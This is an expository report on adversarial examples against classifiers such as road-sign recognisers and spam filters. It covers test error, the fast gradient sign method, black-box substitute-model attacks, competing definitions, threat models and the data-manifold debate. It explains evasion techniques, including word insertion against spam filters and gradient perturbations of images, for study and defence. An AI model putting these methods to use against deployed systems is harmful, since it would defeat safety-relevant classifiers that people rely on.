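# Adversarial Examples and the Search for Systematic Failures in Deployed Classifiers

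## Classifiers, test error and the first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or built to make a particular machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, a researcher alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a program that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Researchers still study such cases. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is about pairs of pictures that look identical to people but get different labels. Authors disagree about how broadly to use the term, and some reserve it for small alterations of a real input.

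The models discussed here are mostly classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. One example is a classifier that identifies the road sign in a photograph. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, assembled the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public set of 51,840 cropped photographs of German road signs in 43 classes, from speed limits to the warning for crossing deer. A classifier learns to tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign through training rather than hand-written rules. A training program adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters, θ, to lower a loss L(θ, x, y) over the training images. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's score for the correct label y falls.

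### What a test error measures

A model can do well on its training images by memorising them, so Stallkamp and colleagues held back 12,630 images for testing. A classifier's test error is the share of these it gets wrong. The best competition entry, a committee of convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters across an image), labelled 99.46% correctly, compared with 98.84% for the average human volunteer. A later entry on GTSRB's public leaderboard, *Results*, labelled 99.71% correctly.

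Suppose the images and their labels come from a distribution D, which gives every possible labelled image a probability. The test error then estimates the chance that a fresh draw from D lands on a mistake:

P(f(x) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D.

The error set of a classifier contains all the inputs on which it is wrong, including those that no one has ever photographed. Test error measures only how much probability D puts on that set. Even for greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels of grey, there are about 10^2466 possible inputs. Suppose two classifiers both have a test error of 0.54%. The first is wrong only on badly exposed photographs. The second is wrong on the same photographs and also on one peculiar pattern of pixels right beside every image that it classifies correctly. If those patterns have almost no probability under D, testing on random images from D will not distinguish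 the two classifiers.

Even ordinary failures are hard to infer from the error rate. An error of 0.54% on 12,630 images is about 68 images. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single physical sign, a diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, accounted for more than 15% of these errors. The committee misclassified the half of that sign's photographs that were so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly vanished. The benchmark keeps thirty images of each sign, so the test set covers only 421 physical signs. A condition that causes errors on one sign in 5,000 would most likely not appear in the test set.

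D came from the benchmark, whose images were taken from about ten hours of daytime driving in Germany in March, October and November of 2010. A car sold with this classifier would also have to cope with night driving. A classifier's deployment distribution is the inputs it meets in use, with the frequency of each kind. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it meets later. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, for which a state-of-the-art vision model returned the single tag "material".

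Test error is a fair guide to performance only if test inputs and later inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks both parts of this assumption. Attackers can change the distribution by choosing unusual inputs, and they can make the inputs dependent by repeatedly sending one that the classifier gets wrong. The committee has 99.46% accuracy, but it would be wrong every time if an attacker showed it only the 68 photographs it misread.

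### From spam filters to photographs

Spammers used adversarial examples long before anyone made them for image classifiers. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that many papers date the field from 2014, when work on deep networks drew attention, although the first studies go back to 2004.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied a naive Bayes spam filter, which adds up the evidence from each word that a message is spam. Among 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 of the spam and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, an overall error of about 3.3%. A simulated spammer could then add up to twenty words to each spam message, and chose the words that counted most strongly as signs of legitimate mail. The filter then missed all 481 spam messages. Dalvi and colleagues noted that methods for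 tracking gradual change in data do not solve this problem, because they let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier.

Their spammer knew the filter completely, which is unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied an attacker who could only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocked. This attacker could still evade the filter. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median attack changed between 10 and 34 words and took between about 9,000 and 261,000 trial messages. In 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other, the procedure could not start because no change to the body of the message altered the filter's decision.

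Both attacks relied on the filter being linear, meaning that its score was a weighted sum of features. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues replaced these specialized attacks with a general one that repeatedly moves the input a little in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest. They tested it on detectors of malicious PDF files and allowed only additions, because an attacker can easily add parts to such a file but cannot easily delete them without breaking it. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

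The same experiment made neural networks look much safer than they were, because the search failed to find their errors. Far from the boundary between the two classes, a network's score was almost flat, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards regions full of legitimate files, the search worked on the networks too.

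Independently and at about the same time, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the phenomenon in deep image networks and named it "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network's output f(x + r) equal l while keeping all pixel values in the legal range. For every image they tried, on every network, they found a change that was hard to see. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one small network had a test error of 1.54%, but changes with an average size of 0.065, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors on those images, and noise of size 0.3 produced an error rate of 4.3%.

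They also split the 60,000 training digits into halves and trained separate networks on each. Images altered to fool a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes to size 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. Models with no training images in common therefore share some of their errors, a property called transfer.

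### How a gradient changes an input

Most of these results rely on the gradient. During training, a program computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The program can also hold the parameters fixed, use the same calculation to find how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

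Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, cut this down to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes, one for each pixel. The sign function keeps only their signs, so every pixel with a non-zero slope moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. In practice, a last step clips the result to legal pixel values, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

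A classifier with four pixels is enough to see it work. Let it compute the score

g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.5

and answer "80" if the score is positive and "30" if it is negative. The image x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) shows an 80 sign, and its score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the answer is right. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score. The slopes of the score are simply the weights (2, −1, 3, −2), so pixels one and three go down and pixels two and four go up. With ε = 0.1 the new image is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8). Its score is 1.0 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the classifier answers "30". The step lowered the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

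Large images are vulnerable to small changes because the effects add up across pixels. For example, a linear classifier might give each of 1,024 pixels a weight of 0.1 in absolute value and give an image a score of 2, well above the threshold of 0. If every pixel moves by ε = 0.02, about five of 255 grey levels, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.02 × 0.1 × 1,024 = 2.05 and the answer flips. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by only 0.06.

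Real linear classifiers behave the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error of 1.6%. One step with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%, on digits that people could still read. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are also nearly linear, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them less linear in the attack direction than in random directions. The cause remains in dispute.

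The later literature mostly works with one general form of the task, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out clearly:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A perturbation is a change to an existing input, and the norm ‖δ‖ measures its size. Researchers usually use the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. The budget ε is meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same, so experimenters don't have to ask people to label every altered image. The fast gradient sign method tries to find the perturbation within this budget that most increases the classifier's loss, and it does so in one step. A stronger attack takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back if it exceeds the budget. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure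 from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ended at much the same loss every time. This is decent evidence that the procedure finds about the worst points that gradient methods can find, though isolated worse points may still exist.

### What the attacker knows and wants

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires full knowledge of the model. Researchers call this white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black-box" for quite different amounts of access, and Biggio and Roli add that an attacker always knows something, such as what the system is for.

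An attacker can fool a classifier without seeing its internals, because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool another. The attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) submits images to the target, records the labels, trains a substitute network on them, and uses the substitute's gradients to craft adversarial images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) credits this work with the first black-box attack on the German road-sign data. In that attack, the target misclassified over 64% of the altered images, which people could still recognise.

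Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. For example, someone trying to get through a door guarded by face recognition needs the system to identify them as a person with access. In the formula, a targeted attack lowers the loss for the target label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

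### Provoked and unprovoked errors

An attack of any of these kinds proves that an error exists, but not how often it will occur. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie close to virtually every test image but have such low probability that a test set never contains them, though they admitted they did not know how often such inputs appear. If their suggestion is right, a driver could own the car for decades without encountering one. Goodfellow and colleagues drew the more worrying conclusion that classifiers with excellent test results have not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. If so, one would expect these classifiers to have trouble with other unusual inputs too. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that learned classifiers can fail in ways that held-out data may not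 reveal, which is a reason to search for failures deliberately.

But no attacker caused the error on the overexposed right-of-way sign. The image showed a real sign on a road, and the sun or the camera overexposed it. A deployed classifier will make errors like this without anyone provoking them. Can we learn anything about such errors from the ones that people find by searching?

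## Competing definitions of an adversarial example

The committee of networks misclassified the overexposed right-of-way sign without anyone trying to cause the error. Suppose a tester selects the photographs of that sign because the committee misclassifies them, then submits them again. The photographs are adversarial examples by Goodfellow's definition, but they are not, or probably not, by three other published definitions.

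The definition affects what researchers can learn from a search for adversarial examples. If an adversarial example has to be artificial, errors from ordinary use do not count, and the search gives at best indirect evidence about them.

### Four definitions

Many research papers define an adversarial example as a slightly altered copy of an input that the classifier gets right. In symbols, it is an input x + δ for which

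f(x) = y, f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label of x. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, collected eleven definitions from earlier papers, and six of them mention a small, subtle or undetectable change. This definition covers the altered digits of Szegedy and colleagues. It leaves out spam written from scratch, a face behind a mask and every photograph that nobody altered. On the other hand, the formula has no attacker in it, so electrical noise in a camera would produce an adversarial example if it happened to flip the answer.

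The formula also depends on y still being the right answer after the change. Changing text often changes the right answer. Henderson and colleagues describe an attack on a translation program that turned a sentence about a toddler cooking into one containing the words "dog" and "sit". The German output contained "Hund sitzt", which means "dog sits". The attack counted as a success because it had forced chosen words into the output, even though the translation was correct.

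For images, the definition of an adversarial example depends on how one measures distance. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits under several norms. In ordinary Euclidean distance, the closest pair of digits with different labels, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart, while heavy random noise moved a 4 by 4.8 and left it readable. A Euclidean limit large enough to allow the noise would therefore also allow an attacker to turn some 4s into 9s. The maximum norm correctly ranks the noise as the smaller change, at 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair. But no norm of this family matches human vision well. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but is usually a large change in all of them.

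Goodfellow prefers a much broader definition from a 2017 OpenAI blog post, which counts any input as an adversarial example if an attacker "intentionally designed" it to make the model err. This includes spam, disguises and altered road signs of any kind, but not errors that nobody tried to cause. Goodfellow coined the term while helping to write the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and so feels entitled to push a definition, but admits that the field has not agreed on one.

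A third definition comes from Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, which describes a system for screening a classifier's inputs. Here an input x is an adversarial example if

f(x) ≠ g(x) and x ∉ N.

The function g maps an input to the label most people would give it, or to ⊥ if people would think the input does not belong to the task. N is the set of natural inputs, those that the process behind the task produces with non-negligible probability. An altered image that someone prints and photographs still counts as artificial, because the natural process did not produce it.

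Meng excludes natural errors for two reasons. Researchers already call them test errors and attribute them to poor generalisation, and finding them by brute force would require people to collect and label huge numbers of natural images. The first reason is a naming convention and the second concerns labour, so neither shows that natural and artificial errors have different causes.

The boundary of N is also hard to draw. Since nobody knows the natural process exactly, Meng approximates N by the union of natural datasets, such as MNIST. Taken literally, this makes any new photograph unnatural. If N instead includes whatever inputs the task will produce, a night-time picture of a German road sign is natural for a car, even though the benchmark has no night-time pictures. The definition is also oddly broad. A digit classifier must output a digit when given a picture of a tiger, while people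 would answer ⊥, so the picture counts as an adversarial example even if someone uploaded it by accident.

The most recent of the four definitions comes from *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024). It requires an input "specifically crafted to successfully trigger a learned model to output an incorrect answer". It drops the requirement of a small change and the exclusion of natural inputs, and the survey uses a separate term, "grounded", for adversarial examples made from an existing harmless input. The definition excludes inputs that fail to fool the model. The survey's division of adversarial examples into targeted and untargeted ones also leaves no place for such inputs, because it is based on the wrong label that the model outputs. The word "crafted" also seems to rule out a photograph that an attacker merely picked.

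### Goodfellow's three points

Goodfellow adds three remarks to the broad definition, and in each he rejects something other authors assume. One is that the input need not be an altered copy of anything. The unaltered photograph of the apple in a mesh bag counts because Goodfellow looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. So "designed" has to include choosing an input as well as making one.

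Goodfellow also measures mistakes against the correct answer rather than human perception. People are often the best available judges of what a picture shows, but they too fall for illusions. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) needed this distinction in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, because nobody could make an adversarial example for humans if the term meant a departure from human judgment. They altered photographs so that an ensemble of ten networks would, for instance, mistake cats for dogs, and showed them to 38 volunteers for about 65 milliseconds each. The alterations influenced people's answers.

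In practice, though, the broad definition still depends on human judgment. Elsayed and colleagues concede that an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, so its true label is hard to determine. They relied on the usual assumption that a small change leaves the original label correct. An experimenter who adopts the broad definition may therefore still need small changes to judge whether answers are correct.

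Under Goodfellow's definition, an input designed to cause a mistake is an adversarial example even if the classifier labels it correctly. If only successful attempts counted, every classifier would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples. Including failed attempts makes it possible to compare classifiers. If an attacker alters 1,000 photographs, a classifier that misclassifies 300 of them has an error rate of 30%, compared with 60% for one that misclassifies 600.

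Meng counted inputs as adversarial if they fooled an unprotected classifier, then measured how many of them a defended version classified correctly. On MNIST, MagNet classified more than 99% of these inputs correctly for nine of the ten attacks tried. But when the attacker knew the defence and built new inputs against its repair stage, all of them fooled it. Inputs that fooled the unprotected classifier are a poor sample of what an attacker would try next, so it seems better to count all attempts against the system being tested.

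### What an attacker may change

Knowing that someone intends to cause an error does not tell a defender what to prepare for. For that one needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five "action spaces" according to the inputs that they can submit:

- With an *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. The altered photographs of Szegedy and colleagues are the standard laboratory example.
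- With a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker also receives the input but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past a copyright detector. The viewers won't mind.
- With a *non-suspicious input*, the attacker can submit anything that looks real to a person. If a group of people are on a face-recognition watch list, they can send in any one of their number, in any disguise that the guards do not notice.
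- With a *content-constrained input*, the attacker can submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement.
- With an *unconstrained input*, anything goes. A thief with a stolen phone can hold up whatever unlocks it.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found none that convinced them. Subtlety often helps an attacker, but one who can't manage it will do something cruder. Yet nearly all the defence papers they surveyed gave the attacker a random starting image and limited the size of the change. They count well over fifty papers that follow such rules.

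Reports of actual fraud mostly support the claim that attackers begin with easy methods. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of the company ID.me in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. It also describes a study of a commercial phishing page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. This sample would miss attacks that fooled the detector completely, because the detector was not uncertain about those, but it is still decent evidence for the claim.

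A defence that works against one set of allowed changes can be useless against another. Mądry and colleagues had trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and by July 2018 nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed background pixels by any amount but left every pixel on or near the digit alone, and the classifier failed every time. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

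The order of moves also matters. If the attacker settles on a fixed method before the defender trains the classifier, the attack is just another source of images that the defender can collect and train on. Goodfellow says the defender usually wins this version of the game. The game is hard when the defender must commit to a classifier first and the attacker can then adapt to it.

### Four hard cases

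The definitions give different verdicts on cases that come up constantly in practice:

| Case | Small change | Intended error (Goodfellow) | Artificial error (Meng) | Successfully crafted error (Fenaux and Kerschbaum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photograph, submitted because the classifier misreads it | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A dachshund dressed up to fool a hot dog detector | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
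| A stop sign knocked to the ground | No | Depends on the correct answer | Probably not | Depends on the correct answer |
| An altered image that the classifier still gets right | No | Yes | No | No |

The first row is what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until one is misclassified. Against a classifier with a test error of 0.54%, that takes about 185 tries on average. Every defence they surveyed had some test error, so the attack works on all of them. It works better on the many models whose test error rose after the defence was added. Gilmer and colleagues adopt Goodfellow's definition and interpret it to mean that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, not because of any special property of the input. Under that interpretation, the test set attack produces adversarial examples.

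This has happened with a real phone app, "Not Hotdog", which reports whether a photograph shows a hot dog and is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for people who had fooled it. The pictures that worked included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and presumably none of these people had any expertise in machine learning. The granola bar and the cone are in effect test set attacks. The dachshund picture is crafted, because somebody staged it, but it is also an unedited photograph of a real dog. Whether it is "natural" in Meng's sense depends on how often people point the app at costumed dogs, and nobody has a figure for that.

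Papers on defences often open with an attacker who alters a stop sign slightly so that self-driving cars will misread it. Gilmer and colleagues ask why anyone would go to the trouble. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. If the classifier then reports no stop sign facing the road, it may well be right, but the car might still drive through the junction. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that when an attacker has an easier route that requires no labelling error, adversarial examples may not capture what matters about that system's security. Wind also knocks signs over, and some junctions lack a sign they ought to have, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs whether or not they expect attackers.

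### The volume of errors or the ease of finding them

In the same paper, Gilmer and colleagues draw a disputed conclusion from the test set attack. They argue that when a defender is unsure what attackers want and can do, a classifier that is wrong on a larger volume of the inputs open to the attacker can only be easier to attack. On this view, a defence that raises test error makes a system less secure, even if the system withstands small perturbations better.

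Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper, dissents in a separate subsection. He argues that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. The frequency of errors matters most for ordinary use, while security depends on whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against many models. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces exactly one altered image for a given photograph, classifier and step size. That image is a single point with no volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify it. Removing every such point would leave the volume of errors unchanged.

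Both arguments hold, but for different attackers. Someone who submits inputs blindly, like the people who photographed traffic cones, succeeds at a rate equal to the share of errors among those inputs, so halving that share doubles the expected number of tries. An attacker who can compute a gradient, on the classifier itself or on a substitute model, goes more or less directly to an error, and the number of other errors makes little difference. Goodfellow's point seems stronger in general, because an attacker needs only one repeatable error. But it also implies that the ease of finding errors by a clever search doesn't measure how many there are, which is a problem for anyone who uses such a search to judge a classifier's ordinary performance.

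### Official definitions

Standards bodies have not settled the term. NIST's 2025 taxonomy was meant to standardise the field's vocabulary, and its glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model in deployment. Under this definition, the sample must be modified and the attack must succeed, but the change need not be small. In the body of the document, NIST describes adversarial examples in one place as similar to the original sample, and in another as samples whose label the attacker can change at will, often with only a minimal perturbation. It also counts a man who wore wigs to get false driving licences past a face-recognition check as a real-world evasion attack, although a man in a wig is not obviously a modified version of any earlier sample.

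European texts tend to emphasize intent. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it also calls "adversarial examples". This wording is close to Goodfellow's and doesn't mention how large the change to the input is or whether the model is fooled. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, has no entry for "adversarial example". It defines an "adversarial attack" as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, but lists the corruption of training data as one type, which most researchers treat as a separate subject. ISO/IEC's *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, an international standard, came out on 14 October 2026,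 after papers had used "adversarial example" in different ways for thirteen years.

### The definition used from here on

From here on, an adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or built to make a particular model err, whether or not the model errs. This is Goodfellow's definition, but it states explicitly that the input can be chosen as well as built. The person responsible may be a tester with no hostile aim, as Goodfellow was with the apple. Under this definition, experiments with small perturbations study one of several kinds of adversarial example.

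The main reason to prefer this definition is that the others require too many assumptions in advance. Experiments should determine whether deliberately found errors resemble those of ordinary use, and excluding natural inputs by definition would settle part of that question without testing it. It would also exclude collections such as ImageNet-A, which consists of unmodified photographs that researchers selected because a model misclassified them. Counting failed attempts is also useful because the number of tries a search needs is one of the main things to know about it.

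The drawback of this definition is that nobody can recognise an adversarial example just by looking at it. The overexposed right-of-way sign counts as one when a tester submits it to cause an error, but not when a car happens to drive past it.

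## How an adversarial input differs from an unrepresentative one

There are three separate questions to ask about an input: whether it is rare in the deployment distribution, whether the model gets it wrong, and whether someone selected it by a process that depends on this particular model. People often mix these up when they explain adversarial examples as strange or unusual inputs.

### Rarity, error and selection

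A classifier can be accurate on inputs that differ from its training data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. The network was right about 98.75% of new curves from the program that had drawn its training images, and about 98.72% of curves from a second program, whose output it had never trained on. Another classifier could learn to tell the two kinds of curve apart, so they did differ.

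Classifiers can also fail on common inputs. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a field study in Thailand of a model that diagnoses diabetic eye disease. The model had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but in the clinics it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. These missing grades were failures, though not quite wrong labels, and nobody had picked the photographs to cause them.

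The eye photographs were common in deployment but presumably rare in the training data. From here on, this report calls an input unrepresentative if it is rare or absent in the training data, whether or not the model gets it wrong. Training data seldom matches the deployment distribution perfectly, so inputs that are rare in one may be more common in the other.

All eight combinations of answers to the three questions can occur:

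| Input | Rare in use? | Model fails? | Selected using this model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear road sign in daylight | No | No | No |
| A badly lit photograph at the Thai eye clinics | No | Yes | No |
| A curve from an unfamiliar drawing program | Yes | No | No |
| The overexposed right-of-way sign, passed by chance | Yes | Yes | No |
| An ordinary photograph that a tester wrongly expects to fool the model | No | No | Yes |
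| An ordinary photograph resubmitted because the model misreads it | No | Yes | Yes |
| An altered image that the model still gets right | Yes | No | Yes |
| An altered image that fools the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Inputs can also depend on the model without anyone wanting it to err. Freiesleben and Grote separate natural distribution shifts, such as new cameras or a different mix of patients, from adversarial ones, in which the environment adapts to the model in ways that reduce its accuracy. They also describe a case that fits neither group. If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets treated first, high-risk patients and people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, and the remaining patients then differ from those in the training data. The model caused this shift, but the patients who stay are not adversarial examples.

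Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, instead defines an adversarial example as an input close to some original that the model gets wrong, regardless of anyone's intentions. Freiesleben compares such inputs with counterfactual explanations, which explain a decision by giving the smallest change that would have reversed it. The same search can produce both. For example, a bank's program might tell a rejected applicant that a salary €5,000 higher and one loan fewer would have been enough for approval. A dishonest applicant might find that falsely claiming to own two more pets is also enough.

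Freiesleben then imagines an image classifier that is never wrong. One can still search for the closest image to a given 3 that gets a different label, and find a 9 that looks a lot like the 3. But nothing fools this classifier, so Freiesleben says it has no adversarial examples. The thought experiment shows that a search for a changed answer doesn't always find an error. It's less convincing as a reason to ignore selection, because under the definition used here, the perfect classifier has an error rate of 0% on adversarial examples.

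It can also be unclear whether the model is wrong. Freiesleben notes that some inputs have no true label, because experts disagree about them or because they are too unrealistic to have one. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises a different doubt in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). Researchers had mostly treated the patterns in an altered image that influence a network as either noise or real regularities that people cannot perceive. Buckner suggests that some of them may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. When a train passes, for example, a naive listener concludes that the horn itself changes pitch, while someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the change to estimate the train's speed.

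Buckner's suggestion makes little practical difference for road signs, because an 80 sign with altered pixels is still an 80 sign. It matters more in fields like protein folding, where networks predict things that people cannot check by looking.

### Finding an error by trying often enough

Selection can make a good classifier look bad without any unusual inputs. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1 ordinary input in 1,000, and that a tester tries 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the deployment distribution. The chance of finding at least one error is

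1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on one in 1,000 representative inputs. A tester who tries 3,000 such inputs will find three errors on average. If the tester publishes only the errors, the classifier will be wrong on every published example, even though all 3,000 inputs were representative.

Readers can't learn anything about the error rate from such a result unless they know how many inputs the tester tried. A classifier that errs on only 1 input in 10,000 would still give the same tester a 26% chance of finding an error. People who post a picture online because it fooled an app usually don't say how many pictures they tried.

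Errors found by testing inputs at random are a fair sample of the errors the classifier will make in use. Suppose that 1% of the pictures a car takes are night scenes, and that the classifier gets 5% of those wrong and 0.05% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1 in 1,000, and about half of the errors the tester finds will be on night scenes. The tester would be right to conclude that the classifier has a problem at night.

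A gradient-based search for errors goes wherever the loss rises fastest, regardless of how often the camera produces such images, so the errors it finds are not a fair sample of those that occur in use. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, argue that resistance to adversarial attacks is therefore not necessarily a valid measure of resistance to naturally occurring changes. The distance from an image to the nearest error measures how much an attacker has to change the image, but not how often dirt, weather or a new lens will change it in that way.

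### The data manifold

Many researchers think that the usual altered images are not merely rare, but are images that the process behind the data could never produce.

A greyscale picture of 60 by 60 pixels is a list of 3,600 numbers, so it is a point in a space with 3,600 dimensions. Almost all points in this space look like random static. If a program draws the letter A and can only slide it sideways and rotate it, two numbers determine each picture. The program's pictures therefore form a two-dimensional surface that curves through the larger space, called a manifold. The data manifold is the thin region of the input space that contains the inputs the data-generating process can produce. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) describes the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real-world data also tend to concentrate on manifolds with few dimensions.

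The off-manifold claim is that adversarial perturbations push an image off this surface. Training only corrects a classifier's answers on the surface, so its answers beside the surface could be almost anything. Freiesleben similarly explains why a search for a nearby image with a different label so often ends in an error. There are few labels, the training images of different classes lie far apart, and the images outside the training set vastly outnumber those in it. The classifier is therefore very likely to be extrapolating on the nearest image with a different label.

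But an image that is new to the classifier can still lie on the manifold, as do the night-time road signs missing from the German benchmark. Freiesleben considers such realistic but unseen inputs the dangerous ones.

It is hard to test whether a photograph has left the manifold, because nobody can write down the process that produces photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses corrupt images in different ways and that compression adds artefacts, so an odd pattern of pixels might be impossible or might be what a cheap camera produces. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* adds a little Gaussian noise to every image, which gives every point in the space some probability, so strictly nothing is off the manifold. Labels can be doubtful too. One photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled pictures, prominently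 shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

Kindermans and Staats object to calling adversarial examples "out of distribution" because the notion applies poorly to a single image. The 68 road-sign photographs that the committee of networks misclassified came from the same source as the rest of the test set, so they are in distribution. Taken as a separate collection, however, they follow a very different distribution, with a much higher share of overexposed signs. Each photograph belongs to both collections, and nothing about the photograph alone determines which distribution it came from.

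A high probability does not make an input representative. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. A typical sequence has about 60 heads, though each such sequence is much less probable than 100 heads. Similarly, an image can be more probable than any typical photograph and still look unlike anything a camera has produced.

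### Letters from a known process

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by generating their own images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, wrote a program that randomly shifts, shears, rescales and rotates the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the image.

Stutz and colleagues attacked classifiers by changing the pixels in images of letters drawn by a program. For each altered image, they then looked for the closest image the program could have drawn of the same letter in the same font. This was almost always the original, so the changes had moved the images at nearly a right angle to the manifold of images the program could draw.

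This finding confirms that the altered images are off the manifold, but not that they fool the classifier for that reason. Random noise would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. The images have 784 pixels, and only six directions run along the manifold, so a random direction has on average only 6/784 of its squared length along it.

A second experiment is more informative. Instead of changing pixels, Stutz and colleagues changed the six numbers, so that each attack produced another letter that the program could have drawn. They call the result x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example if

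f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Here p is the true distribution of images and labels, and the second condition ensures that y is still the best answer after the change. Such examples exist, but they were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images between 250 and 40,000. With more images, test error fell and the on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of the pixel attacks barely changed, except in classifiers trained to resist them.

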